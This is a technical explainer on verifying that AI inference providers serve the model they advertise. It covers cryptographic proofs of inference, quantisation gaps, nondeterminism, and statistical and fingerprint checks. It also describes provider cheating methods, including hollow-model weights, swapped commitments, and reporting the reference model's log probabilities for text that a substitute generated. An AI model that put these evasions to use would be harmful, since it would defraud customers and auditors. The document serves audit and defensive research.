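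Sable proves more about each answer, but its proofs are larger. The proof for 4,096 tokens is 134.8 mebibytes and takes 18.8 seconds to check on one CPU core. For a single sequence of 16,384 tokens, the proof takes 397.5 seconds to generate and is 345.7 mebibytes, because attention compares every token with all earlier ones, so the work grows with the square of the length. Solberg also ran the prover on two newer models at 4,096 tokens, which took 121.8 seconds for Qwen3-32B and 84.7 seconds for the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B.

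An auditor who has a suitable GPU may have little use for such a proof. Solberg's software computes the same 4,096 tokens in 1.86 seconds, a tenth of the time it takes to check the proof on a CPU core. Solberg estimates that a better-optimised verifier might need only a few seconds. But as long as Sable is safe only for open weights, anyone with the right hardware can run the model again, so the proof is most useful to people without that hardware.

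The start-up Attestable claims to have solved the problem commercially. Infobae cites its reported speed of 53 to 77 tokens per second, on a different model from FlashProve's. The company labels its benchmarks as alpha results from a single H100, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. Infobae also notes that Attestable hasn't published its code, so outsiders can't yet test its claims.

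### The price of exact arithmetic

FlashProve and Sable both prove statements about an integer version of the model, but providers normally serve a floating-point version. Floating-point results can change with the hardware and the other requests in the batch, so there is no single correct output to prove. To use either system, a provider has to serve its customers the integer version.

FlashProve's documentation shows the effect of ignoring this. Anthropic's researchers compared 192 replies generated by ordinary floating-point software with the integer model's top choices, and Ticong reports that none matched at every position. An honest provider using the right weights would therefore have failed an exact check on all 192 replies. A full match is unlikely because FlashProve's integer model and the 16-bit original prefer different next tokens at 6.8% of positions on a standard text. If positions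 were independent, a 50-token reply would match throughout only about 3% of the time.

Sable's integer model departs further from its original. Solberg compared both it and a version in FP8, a common 8-bit format, with the 16-bit Qwen2.5-32B. The integer model's top-ranked next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions, compared with 95.5% for FP8. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, rose by 8.3% for the integer model and 0.7% for FP8. The loss on practical tests was smaller. The integer model's score fell from 83.2% to 81.8% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and from 88.6% to 88.0% on a set of school math problems.

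The largest cause Solberg could identify for the gap between Sable and the original was the 8-bit rounding of the queries and keys, two sets of numbers in the attention step. Using 12 bits instead closed 37% of the gap, but proving that version would take an estimated 1.3 times as long at 4,096 tokens and 1.7 times as long at 16,384. The lookup tables were not the cause. When Solberg replaced Sable's table-based softmax with a precise one, the gap didn't shrink, and Wang measured a change in perplexity below 0.0001 from NanoZK's tables.

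Some customers might accept a slightly worse model in return for a proof. But if a provider advertises the 16-bit model and proves the output of the integer one, the proof is valid but covers a different model from the one advertised.

### Audits first, every answer later

Proofs of inference currently suit cases where someone can wait and only some answers need checking. At a public GPU rental price of $2.50 an hour, Solberg estimates that a proof for a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents. Computing the request costs about 0.13 cents at the same price. FlashProve needs around 72 times as much GPU time as an ordinary server, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested. At the 72-fold rate, a provider that wanted to prove every answer would need 72,000 extra GPUs for every thousand it uses to serve customers.

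Those ratios depend heavily on the workload. Solberg's test requests contain a long prompt and only 16 generated tokens, and processing a prompt takes much less time per token than generating an answer. Generating 500 tokens for a single user would take Solberg's software about 20 seconds, and a proof for the same total length would take about 92 seconds, less than five times as long. Real services generate answers for many users at once, which greatly reduces the computing time per answer, so the ratio for a busy provider lies between this one and the earlier ones.

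Proving only a sample of answers reduces the added computing cost in proportion. If the provider has to prove one answer in a thousand, a 72-fold overhead adds about 7% to its computing bill. The auditor must pick the answers after the provider has sent them, or the provider could run M for those alone. Exact arithmetic helps because it lets the provider recreate the same computation weeks later from the stored tokens and nonce. The proof also remains valid over time because, unlike a hardware receipt, it doesn't depend on a secret signing key.

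Wang suggests similar uses for NanoZK, including audit logs, sampled checks, and medical or legal decisions where a delay of minutes is acceptable. An evaluator could use a few proofs from the public service to confirm that the service runs the model it tested. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026) reports that Anthropic has suggested such proofs might also help verify compliance with agreements on the pace of AI development. In both cases, the parties can pay for a small number of proofs and wait for the results.

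Proofs would have to be much smaller for ordinary customers to receive one with every answer. The main idea for shrinking them is recursion, in which the prover runs the verifier's check itself and produces a second, shorter proof that the check succeeded. Solberg estimates that the first stage would add about 10% to Sable's proving time, and has built the part that handles hashing. The later stages, which would also hide the weights, don't exist yet. Memory also limits the length of the text. Sable ran out of GPU memory in tests at 32,000 tokens, and FlashProve stops at 1,024, which is too short for many conversations.

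The other obstacle is the switch to integer arithmetic, which at least one project is trying to avoid. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) claims to prove answers, including their random sampling, from standard, unmodified floating-point serving software, while keeping the system prompt and the model's private reasoning secret. A proof for Qwen3-0.6B, a model with about 600 million parameters, took 450 seconds of GPU time, almost five times as long as Sable needs for a model 50 times larger. The argument that the fastest version hides the weights is still incomplete.

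## What a valid proof still does not say about the model

If provers become fast enough for a customer to receive a proof with every answer, each proof will tie the answer to a commitment. But the customer asked for a model by name, so someone has to establish that the commitment is to the model with that name.

When a model's weights are open, anyone can check its commitment in Solberg's proposed registry by converting the checkpoint to integers with the published program, computing a commitment from the result, and comparing the two. Outsiders can't do this for a closed model. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which the provider publishes a hash or similar commitment to the model. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) calls the resulting guarantee "commitment-relative" because it ties the output to whatever weights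 the provider committed to, not to any outside reference.

The loophole for secret models in enclaves therefore remains open. A provider can commit to M' from the first day, call it M, and produce a valid proof for every answer.

A customer's ability to catch a mislabeled model depends on who sells it. If OpenAI published a commitment to GPT-4o-mini, a reseller that passed off a small open model as GPT-4o-mini could not produce proofs that match the commitment. But a developer that sells its own model decides which weights the name refers to, and for a brand-new model the commitment more or less defines the name. The developer's claim can then be false only if the committed weights differ from those it used elsewhere, such as to earn published test scores or to run a trial that persuaded the customer to sign a contract.

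### Registered and tested commitments

A public registry can at least keep a provider from changing its commitment unnoticed, as the public log does for signed models. *VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) includes registration in its design for a service that proves the scores of reward models, which rate the answers of other models. Each new checkpoint gets a new identifier, and old proofs remain valid under the old one. A customer can insist on one version or refuse another.

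If the registry only records the commitment, customers learn nothing about the weights behind it. In the design by Liang and colleagues, a trusted registrar receives the weights, checks their structure and numerical range, and fixes the commitment. The range also affects security, because Solberg's soundness proof assumes that every committed weight lies between −127 and 127. For closed weights, Solberg suggests that the provider prove this once per release. These checks don't test how well the model works, and Liang and colleagues exclude both model quality and correct registration from their protocol's guarantees.

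An evaluator can supply the missing information by testing the committed weights. If the company shares the weights in confidence, the evaluator can recompute the commitment, run the tests on its own machines and publish the scores with the commitment. Otherwise, it can test the model through the API and demand a proof for each answer. At FlashProve's reported speed, proofs for a thousand requests of 1,024 tokens would take one H100 about 2.6 hours, though by default each proof checks only one token. Customers can then apply the scores to any answer proved against the same commitment, much as they could with an audit certificate from an enclave.

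This works only as long as the commitment stays the same. With FlashProve, the provider has to commit again after about 16 million requests. A commitment that hides the weights contains fresh randomness, so the new value looks unrelated to the old one even if the weights are identical. Customers can't tell a routine renewal from a change of model. The provider would have to prove that both commitments contain the same weights, or the evaluator would have to repeat the tests.

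### Hollow models

Gong and colleagues show that a provider can also mislead customers about a model's size. In their scenario, the architecture is public and the weights are private. The provider commits to the weights before serving anyone and can't change them afterwards. The customer sees only the prompt, the answer and the proof, without hardware attestation or fingerprinting.

The provider has a small model but declares a much larger architecture. It chooses weights that make the large network always give the same output as the small model, and commits to those weights. It then answers customers by running the small model. If an auditor asks for a proof, the provider proves that the large network gives the answer the customer received, and the verifier accepts.

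Gong and colleagues tested this with the proof system zkGPT on a desktop processor. The small model had 6 layers of width 512, and the declared one had 12 layers of width 1,024. An honest model of the declared size took 2.4 times as long as the small one to process a prompt and 3.1 times as long to generate text. The hollow model was as fast to serve as the small one. Its proofs were the same size as the honest large model's and took almost exactly as long to generate.

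Gong and colleagues stress that the attack doesn't break the soundness of the proof system. The committed weights, arranged in the declared architecture, do turn the prompt into the answer. The advertised parameter count is also true, since the commitment covers that many numbers. But the proof doesn't establish that anyone did the work of a large model. Gong and colleagues found a glossary from Ledger, a maker of cryptocurrency wallets, that wrongly describes such certificates as "confirming that a certain computation has been done".

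The hollow provider saves money only if audits are rare, because it has to pay the full price of proving the large network each time it is audited. FlashProve's overhead of about 72 times ordinary serving comes from a different system but gives a sense of scale. At that overhead, if auditors ask for a proof of one answer in a thousand and an honest answer costs 1 unit to serve, the honest provider spends 1.072 units per answer on average. The hollow provider spends about 0.39, which is 63% less. If customers demand a proof for every answer, the hollow provider saves less than 1%.

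The reviewers who accepted the paper doubted that providers would have much reason to exaggerate a model's size. They pointed out that users often judge a model by its answers, so a large exaggeration might be noticeable and a small one might not be profitable. Gong and colleagues reply that even a modest exaggeration can be profitable for a provider with many customers. The reviewers' objection is convincing for customers who pay for good answers. If an evaluator tested the committed weights, the scores measure the hollow model's actual performance, and the customer gets the model the evaluator tested. The attack causes harm where size itself matters, for example if the price or a regulation depends on the number of parameters. Even without fraud, parameter count is a poor measure of computation, because mixture-of-experts models such as Llama 4 Maverick use only some of their parameters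 for each token.

With open weights, the attack fails if the verifier compares the commitment with one computed from M's published checkpoint, because the hollow weights don't match. Gong and colleagues exclude this case from the start. For closed weights, they consider having the provider prove that its weight matrices aren't zero. This would add a lot of work to every proof, and the provider might find other weights that pass the test and still allow the shortcut. They expect it would be difficult in general to prove that no such shortcut exists.

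Auditors could also test the model's behaviour. Gong and colleagues suggest sending unusually complex prompts during audits, comparing the answers to paraphrased prompts, and switching off parts of the network to see whether the output changes. They present these tests as ways to make cheating riskier, not as guarantees. The last test needs the provider's cooperation, since only the provider can switch off parts of a closed model. Ordinary benchmarks help even less, because a model's score doesn't reliably indicate its size.

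### A correct result and the process behind it

Hollow models are possible because an inference proof covers a result and not the process that led to it. Similarly, 7 × 8 = 56 is true whether you multiplied the numbers, looked up the answer or guessed it.

Even an honest provider that uses Sable proves a later pass over the finished text, not the run that generated it. The integer model is deterministic, so both runs lead to the same tokens and it doesn't matter which one the provider proves. At temperature zero, a server can also store an answer with its proof and send both again when another customer enters the same prompt. The second customer gets a valid proof even though the server didn't run the model for them, which Solberg calls harmless.

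The text could even come from M'. Suppose M' writes an answer at temperature zero, and every token happens to be the one M would have picked. The provider can then prove the answer under M's commitment, and the customer has exactly the text M would have written. Many servers deliberately use a small model this way. In speculative decoding, it drafts a few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, which is faster than generating them one by one. If M would have picked a different token, the provider has no valid proof for the draft and has to correct it.

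For most purposes this is enough. A hospital that chose a model for its score on a medical exam needs that model's answers, and a valid proof rules out any other answer. The same is true for an evaluator who wants to know how M responds to a dangerous request. Neither has much reason to care which processor first produced the answer.

But a proof of the result is not enough to verify a claim about what the provider did. A customer who pays for computing work can't learn from the proof how much work the provider did. If a contract requires a patient's data to stay in one country, a provider could still send the prompt abroad for the answer and generate the proof at home. The proof also doesn't rule out that a second model read the prompt.

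This limits how much proofs could help verify agreements on the pace of AI development, a use Anthropic has suggested. A company could prove that certain outputs came from a permitted model, but not that it ran no other model on the rest of its hardware. Showing that would require evidence about the machines. The receipts from enclaves provide some of this evidence, if one trusts the hardware, but only for the enclaves that issue them.

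### Binding a proof to its request

A correct proof can also be attached to the wrong request. Liao and colleagues give the example of a marketplace where workers submit answers, a provider scores them with a reward model, and a third company pays the workers based on the scores. If a worker disputes a payment, the score alone is no evidence that the provider used the right model or that the score belongs to that worker's answer. Liao and colleagues therefore tie each proof to six fields.

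| Field | What it fixes | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| request identifier | the requester, hashes of the prompt and answer, a nonce and the applicable policy | reusing an old score for a new answer |
| weight commitment | the registered checkpoint | naming a different model after the fact |
| configuration | the rounding rules and lookup tables | switching to coarser arithmetic |
| verifier | the program that checks the proof | checking the proof under other rules |
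| task order | the sequence of steps in the computation | rearranging the parts of the proof |
| export digest | a hash of the whole package for the auditor | altering the package after delivery |

To show why these fields matter, Liao and colleagues built a simpler system for comparison that proves the computation but treats the other information as an unprotected label. They ran both on two very small models. The simpler system detected changes to the proof and the score, but accepted six substitutions in which the attacker changed the request identifier, the configuration, the weight commitment, the verifier or the order of the steps, or replayed an old result. The system with the bound fields rejected all six. In a further test, it was given complete proofs from models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. At each size, it rejected all 13 attacks and accepted the one valid proof.

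The comparison doesn't show that other proof systems have this weakness, since Liao and colleagues chose which fields to leave out of the simple one. They acknowledge that general proof systems can bind the same fields, and Sable already binds several of them. The results are more useful as a warning to customers, who can learn very little from the label "verified inference" until they know which fields the verifier checks. For example, a proof that leaves out the weight commitment doesn't identify the weights.

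Generating a complete package took from 49.8 seconds for a 1-billion-parameter model and 256 tokens to 206.1 seconds for an 8-billion-parameter model and 512 tokens. Liao and colleagues ran each setting one to five times on one A100 GPU and a server with 192 processor cores. Auditors needed 1.94 to 5.11 seconds to check a package. A reward model produces a single score in one forward pass, so these times don't apply to a chatbot that writes hundreds of tokens.

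Connecting the proof to the committed weights takes most of the time. In the 206-second case, proving the computation took about 21 seconds and opening the commitment took 155. The provider must repeat the openings for each request because the points to open depend on the request. The openings also reveal some information about the weights to the auditor, as Sable's proofs do.

For payments between companies that don't trust one another, Liao and colleagues add a much smaller proof that a program on a blockchain can check. This proof covers only some of the consistency checks, and the program doesn't verify the full computation, so anyone who relies on the proof also needs the auditor's verdict.

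### The model in the proof and the model people know

Like Sable and FlashProve, Liao and colleagues' system proves an integer version of the model. They compared this version with the ordinary one on 200 pairs of answers for each model and text length. The two versions ranked the same answer higher in 93.5% to 99% of cases. Agreement was at least 97.5% for texts of 128 tokens but 93.5% to 95% for texts of 1,024 tokens, probably because rounding errors add up over longer texts.

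A reversed preference isn't always a mistake. Measured against the benchmark's labels, the integer version ranged from 4 percentage points worse than the original to 2 points better. But if a worker's pay depends on such a comparison, up to one result in fifteen could change with the version used, so the contract has to name the integer version.

Liao and colleagues propose that services accept a configuration if it agrees with the original at least 97% of the time, and accept it with a warning if agreement is between 93.5% and 97%. They also set limits on the errors in the scores, and the 8-billion-parameter model exceeded those limits at 1,024 tokens. The 93.5% threshold is the lowest agreement they measured, so it looks more like a description of their results than an independent standard.

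This gap also affects the evaluator who tests a committed model. Scores from the 16-bit original don't automatically apply to the integer version, so the evaluator should test the integer version directly. Solberg points out that Sable's proof doesn't involve the original checkpoint, and wants anyone who deploys the system to report the integer model's accuracy.

Song's proofs of ordinary floating-point inference would avoid this problem, but such a check presumably has to accept a range of results. In tests with five models, Song's checks wrongly rejected none of about 1.85 million blocks of matrix arithmetic. All 14 attempts to cheat on a proof for one small model also failed. These results suggest that honest providers will pass, but they are weaker evidence of how far a dishonest provider could alter M, for example by quantising it lightly, and stay within the accepted range.

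### What goes into the first layer

The proof by Liao and colleagues starts with the numbers that enter the network's first layer. They concede that it doesn't cover the tokenizer or the step that turns tokens into those numbers. This leaves the request binding incomplete. The request identifier contains a hash of the worker's answer, but the proof doesn't show that the numbers came from that answer. If the provider prepares the numbers itself, it could score a good answer and attach the identifier of a bad one.

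Sable covers the conversion of tokens into numbers but leaves tokenization to the customer, whose software has to use the right tokenizer and chat template. A provider could have given a valid proof for the faulty Kimi K2 server whose prompts lacked a marker, because the model did process those prompts. A customer who prepared the tokens with the correct template would have noticed that the token sequences differed.

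Companies often want to keep their system prompts secret, and Song lists the hidden prompt among the things customers of closed models can't verify. Proving an answer without revealing the prompt is risky if the provider can choose the prompt afterwards. The provider could let M' write the answer and then give M a hidden prompt to repeat it word for word. If M did, the provider could truthfully prove that M's weights turned the complete input into the answer. To prevent this, the provider has to commit to the hidden prompt before seeing the customer's question, and the verifier has to check every proof against that commitment.

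The reasoning budget is also on Song's list. If the proof covers the hidden reasoning, the provider can't choose the words, because M has to generate them. But the provider can still cut the reasoning short, as the resellers of Gemini-2.5-flash may have done, and a proof will reveal this only if the proved statement includes the budget.

For some inputs, no proof exists. Sable's integer model is undefined whenever an intermediate number leaves its permitted range, so even an honest prover cannot produce a proof. If the weights are open, the customer can run the integer model and confirm that this happened. Otherwise, the customer can't distinguish a real failure from a false claim of failure by a provider that answered with M'.

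## Re-running the computation against a reference copy

A verifier with M's weights and a suitable GPU may not need a proof, because it can run the request through its own copy of M and compare the result with what the provider sent. But even at temperature zero, the same weights and prompt often produce different text when the provider is honest. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several commercial services, compared the answers with those from their own copies of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and found no exact matches.

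### Why the same model gives different answers

Computers round after each floating-point addition, so a total can depend on the order of the terms. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004 and rounds to 1,000. Adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Most models run in a 16-bit format that is about this precise.

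A GPU splits each long sum among many small processors and combines their partial totals. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the split depends on the batch size, the number of requests the server handles together. A customer's result can therefore change with the number of other customers online. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (quoted in Willison, 2025) identifies this varying load as the main reason nearly all services give inconsistent answers.

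*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) lists other causes. The order of additions can change with the type and number of GPUs, the version of NVIDIA's software, and the kernel (the GPU program for a particular operation). It can also differ between processing a finished text in one pass and generating it token by token. In some mixture-of-experts models, the other requests in the batch affect which part of the network handles a token.

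These differences are tiny and usually leave the text unchanged, but they can change which token is chosen when two are almost tied. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) cites earlier work which found that the probabilities of the top two tokens differed by only a fraction of a percent where runs diverged. Once two runs choose different tokens, each continues from a different text, and the answers diverge further. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero produced 80 different answers.

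### Making the arithmetic repeatable

To fix this, the lab wrote batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these, all 1,000 runs gave the same answer. The kernels are slower because they give up some shortcuts that suit particular batch sizes. In one test, a task took 42 seconds instead of 26, according to a summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* on OpenAI's developer forum. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that vLLM and SGLang have both adopted the approach. The paper's own system keeps the faster kernels, replays the tokens in batches of a fixed shape, and goes back to correct any that differ. It does this extra work only for customers who need repeatable answers.

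Servers vary more than batch size. *Vosti* (2026) proposes a stricter standard, under which the logits must be identical to the last bit however the server schedules the request, including how it divides a long prompt and whether it reuses earlier work on the same opening text. If a provider meets this standard and the verifier has the same hardware and software, the check is a simple comparison. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service built on this principle. The service does not allow even a one-bit difference, because the verifier could not tell whether it came from an honest disagreement or a dishonest one.

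Batch-invariant kernels still give different results on different types of GPU. In *Verde*, Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) address this with RepOps, a library that fixes the order of additions on all supported hardware. They use it to settle disputes between providers:

1. The customer sends the same request to two providers and accepts the answer if they agree.
2. If they disagree, a referee asks both for hashes of their intermediate results and finds the forward pass in which they first differ.
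3. For that pass, each provider sends hashes of the inputs and outputs of every operation, in an agreed order. The referee looks for the first operation where the hashes differ.
4. The referee recomputes that single operation and rejects any provider whose result is wrong.

The customer can act as the referee, since one operation takes about a hundredth of the compute needed to run the model. The referee knows M's weights, so it can catch a provider that ran M' at the first operation where the different weights change the result.

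The customer has to pay for the computation at least twice. RepOps adds less than 30% to the time for large matrix multiplications and about 60% for running a Llama model with a billion parameters. This still takes far less computation than a cryptographic proof. Arun and colleagues guarantee a correct answer if at least one provider is honest, but if both cheat, the referee may accept a wrong one. Repeatable arithmetic makes this failure easier to miss, because if two providers both save money by running the same 4-bit copy of M, their answers will match exactly and there will be no dispute to settle.

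### Comparing with a tolerance

If the arithmetic isn't repeatable, the verifier has to allow for the differences an honest server would produce and flag larger ones. *IMMACULATE* (2026) suggests imagining an ideal run of M at full precision. An honest server's results differ from that run only by rounding errors, which follow a stable pattern. A different model or heavy quantisation produces larger, systematic errors.

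To measure such errors, the verifier feeds the prompt and the provider's answer into M together and sees what M computes at each position, after the words the customer received. If the verifier generated its own answer instead, a single changed token would make the two texts diverge. Checking the existing answer takes one pass because all the tokens are already there. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that a GPU processes text three to five times faster this way than when generating it, and Ong and colleagues claim checks up to 100 times faster than the original inference.

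How much the verifier can learn depends on what the provider sends along with the answer.

### Text alone

A verifier can always examine the text, which can be enough to detect an unrelated model, as in the audit of shadow APIs. Quantised copies are much harder to detect. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish the texts of four models from those of their 8-bit versions, using 10,000 training texts from each version. Accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.65%, no better than chance. The same type of classifier had previously reached about 98% when distinguishing different models, and around 80% when distinguishing larger and smaller models from one series.

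Benchmarks didn't help much either. The 8-bit version of Llama-3-70B scored 77.84% on the MMLU exam, compared with 78.17% for the original. A provider that doesn't disclose its temperature can also blame a slightly low score on that setting.

Cai and colleagues then tried a two-sample test, which compares many answers from the service with many from a reference copy. Let $k$ count the positions at which two answers have the same token. If $x$ and $x'$ are answers from the reference copy, and $y$ and $y'$ are from the service, the test computes

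$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many pairs. Suppose two answers from the same source agree at 12 positions on average, but answers from different sources agree at only 9. The result is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. If both sources ran the same model, it would be close to zero. The auditor then repeatedly shuffles the answers between the two groups to see how large the result gets by chance.

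The researchers set the test to raise a false alarm 5% of the time. When an 8-bit copy of a 70-billion-parameter model wrote one answer in five, the alarm rate was about 5%, so the test had no power to detect the substitution. For smaller models, it caught fewer than 20% of cases even when a quantised copy wrote every answer. The distance between two honest hosts of the same model can also be large, so an alarm may reflect only a difference in serving software.

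Mei, Tian and colleagues, who published *API-TAIL* (2026) in October, start from this variation between honest hosts. Providers choose their own temperatures, system prompts and penalties for repeated words, and these choices affect all of a service's answers. A provider that substitutes M' for a few requests produces a few odd answers instead. The method therefore scores each answer separately:

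$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

The surprisal $s_t$ of the token at position $t$ is the negative logarithm of the probability M gives it. $H_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ are the mean and variance of the surprisal of a token drawn from M at that position. If M's own answers would have a total surprisal of about 120 with a standard deviation of 12, an answer with a total of 165 scores (165 − 120)/12 = 3.75.

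The auditor doesn't know the provider's temperature, so it looks for the temperature at which all the answers' scores add up to about zero. This removes most of the shift that an honest provider's settings cause. The auditor then counts the answers that still score above 3.

To decide how many are too many, the researchers generated answers with M in 16 to 19 legitimate set-ups for each type of test. For each set-up, they found the count that 95% of simulated honest audits didn't exceed. They used the largest of these counts as the threshold, which was between 5 and 8 answers out of 200. A provider using any of those set-ups should be falsely flagged in at most 5% of audits.

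The rule worked fairly well on real services. Across 26 endpoints that offered Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B, the highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%. The researchers judged these endpoints to be honest based on the providers' documentation and a short test, so they could not be certain that all of them were. An audit of 200 requests cost less than 16 cents in API fees and took two to eight minutes on one GPU.

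The researchers also simulated substitution by mixing in real answers from other models. When M' wrote 10% of the answers, an audit of 200 requests detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 tests. The two-sample test detected no substitutions when the researchers compared the methods, though they had adapted that test themselves.

The hardest substitute to detect was Qwen3.6-27B, the release before Qwen3.8-27B. On long answers, API-TAIL detected it in 69% of audits when an outside host served it. When the developer's own platform served it, API-TAIL detected it in at most 7% of audits, even with 400 requests and a quarter of them substituted. The model was nominally the same, so the platform's settings probably made the difference.

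API-TAIL is also a poor test for quantisation, because the legitimate set-ups include 8-bit and 4-bit weights. Services that ran 4-bit versions passed nearly every audit of short answers.

A provider can help by working with an auditor before the service starts. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, use the short reasoning summaries some services show next to an answer. The auditor trains a small add-on for each model that makes its summaries use words from a secret list slightly more often, and later counts those words to check which model wrote the summary. The count is weak evidence of which model wrote the answer if the provider generates the answer and the summary separately.

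### Log probabilities

Some services return the logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token. The verifier can compare these log probabilities with those from its own copy at the same positions. They contain much more information than the text, since they can differ even when both models pick the same token. Cai and colleagues consider them the strongest software evidence, sensitive enough to reveal quantisation or a minor change of version. They also found that log probabilities differed slightly between GPU types and between versions of the serving software, even when the provider was running the claimed model.

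Of the eleven providers Cai and colleagues surveyed in March 2025, four returned no log probabilities and two returned only the chosen token's. If a service returned scores for every token in the vocabulary, an auditor could also work out the width of the model's last layer. Several providers restricted a related feature after researchers showed how to use it to recover those scores.

The provider also controls the log probabilities it returns. If it serves M and M' in parallel, it could report M's log probabilities for text that M' generated, perhaps only for requests that look like audits. Log probabilities are therefore good for finding an honest provider's mistakes but are much weaker evidence against a provider that expects the check.

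### Fingerprints of the activations

Activations are even more detailed, but there are too many to send in full. The last layer of Llama-3.1-8B produces 4,096 numbers per token. At 16 bits each, the numbers for 32 tokens take up about 262 kilobytes. Ong and colleagues' method, TOPLOC, reduces this to 258 bytes.

The provider keeps only the 128 largest activations, because rounding affects large values less than small ones. Storing their positions would take more space than storing the values, so the provider stores the coefficients of a polynomial that passes through all 128 pairs of position and value. For example, suppose the two largest values are 7 at position 3 and 11 at position 5. The line $2x + 1$ passes through both points, so the provider sends 2 and 1. If the provider ran M, the verifier's copy of M also has its largest values at positions 3 and 5, and the line gives back 7 and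 11. If the provider ran M' and the verifier's largest values are at positions 2 and 5, the line gives 5 at position 2, which is unlikely to match M's value there. The real system does the same with whole-number remainders and allows for small errors.

Ong and colleagues report that TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or precision in their tests, with no false alarms. Karvonen and colleagues dispute how widely this holds, because TOPLOC uses a single threshold for all models, which they say fails to detect small changes such as quantisation. The problem seems to be the threshold rather than the fingerprints, since when they fitted a separate threshold to each model, they could detect 4-bit quantisation from TOPLOC's data within a few tokens.

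Their own method, Activation-DiFR, compresses the activations by random projection. The provider and the verifier use a shared seed to generate the same random matrix $P$. The provider multiplies its activations $a$ by $P$ and sends the result, which may be only eight numbers. The verifier does the same with its own activations $\hat a$ and measures the distance:

$$d = \lVert Pa - P\hat a \rVert_2$$

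Random projections roughly preserve distances, so a large gap between the original activations usually remains visible in the short version.

Karvonen and colleagues measure detection by AUC, the probability that a random sample from the altered model scores higher than one from an honest set-up. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of their three models, Activation-DiFR separated a 4-bit copy from the original with an AUC of 0.9997 using two tokens. A stricter version of AUC, limited to thresholds that flag fewer than 1% of honest samples, was 0.985. With four tokens, both reached 1.0000. Activation-DiFR's fingerprints were 25–75% smaller than TOPLOC's for the same accuracy.

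However, neither method shows that M generated the text. Karvonen and colleagues call matching activations evidence of "reconstructability" rather than "generation authenticity". In parallel serving, M' generates the text and M processes it to produce the fingerprint, so the fingerprint matches perfectly.

Karvonen and colleagues reply that the provider would still have to run M and would lose the savings it wanted. But their own figures suggest it might still save money. If reading a text costs a third to a fifth as much as generating it, and M' costs 11% as much as M, the provider would spend about 31–44% of what honest service costs. In Liu's timing, however, the double run took nearly as long as honest service, which suggests that the saving can disappear in practice. The size of the saving probably depends on the server.

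### A shared random seed

The verifier can check which model produced the text if it also knows the random numbers used to choose each token. vLLM and similar programs choose tokens with the Gumbel-max method. They multiply a random number by the temperature for each possible token, add the result to that token's logit, and pick the token with the highest total. If the random numbers come from a Gumbel distribution, this method picks each token with exactly its probability. The seed determines all of the random numbers.

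Suppose there are three tokens and the temperature is 1:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Noise from the seed | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Total | 1.8 | 2.1 | 0.4 |

The verifier expects token 2, although token 1 has the highest logit. Karvonen and colleagues' other method, Token-DiFR, measures how far the provider's token $t^*$ falls short of the expected token $\hat t$:

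$$\delta = (\ell_{\hat t} + T g_{\hat t}) - (\ell_{t^*} + T g_{t^*})$$

Here $\ell$ stands for the logits, $g$ for the noise and $T$ for the temperature. If the provider returned token 2, the score is 0. If it returned token 1, the score is 2.1 − 1.8 = 0.3.

An honest provider could return token 1 if rounding moved its logits far enough, but a shift of 0.3 is rare. In honest runs of Llama-3.1-8B on the reference GPU, 99.9% of tokens scored 0.12 or less. Some tokens get an infinite score because the verifier's top-k or top-p rule excludes them. The method caps these and other extreme scores so that a few outliers can't dominate the average.

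More than 98% of tokens match exactly between an honest provider and the verifier. M' therefore has to produce almost exactly the text that M would have sampled with this seed, not just text that is likely under M. As with Sable, the provider must not be able to choose the seed, or it could search for one that fits the output of M'.

Karvonen and colleagues tested a simple attack on detection by cross-entropy, the average surprisal of a text under M. They quantised the model and adjusted its temperature until the average matched the original's. Detection by cross-entropy fell almost to chance, while Token-DiFR still worked.

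Token-DiFR needs more text than activation fingerprints do, because a matching token scores 0 whichever model produced it, and slightly altered models often match the original on over 95% of tokens. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the AUC grew with the number of tokens as follows, with the stricter measure after the slash:

| Tokens | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
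| 100 | 0.978 / 0.792 | 0.832 / 0.537 | 0.528 / 0.499 |
| 300 | 0.999 / 0.977 | 0.922 / 0.587 | 0.556 / 0.498 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.979 / 0.718 | 0.624 / 0.498 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.769 / 0.498 |

The cache holds intermediate results for earlier tokens, and storing them in 8 bits saves memory. Detecting 8-bit storage takes thousands of tokens, so the verifier usually has to pool many answers.

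The provider's only extra task is to accept a seed and disclose how it samples. Karvonen and colleagues haven't tested the method with speculative decoding, but they expect it to work if the provider records whether each token was an accepted draft from the small model or a replacement.

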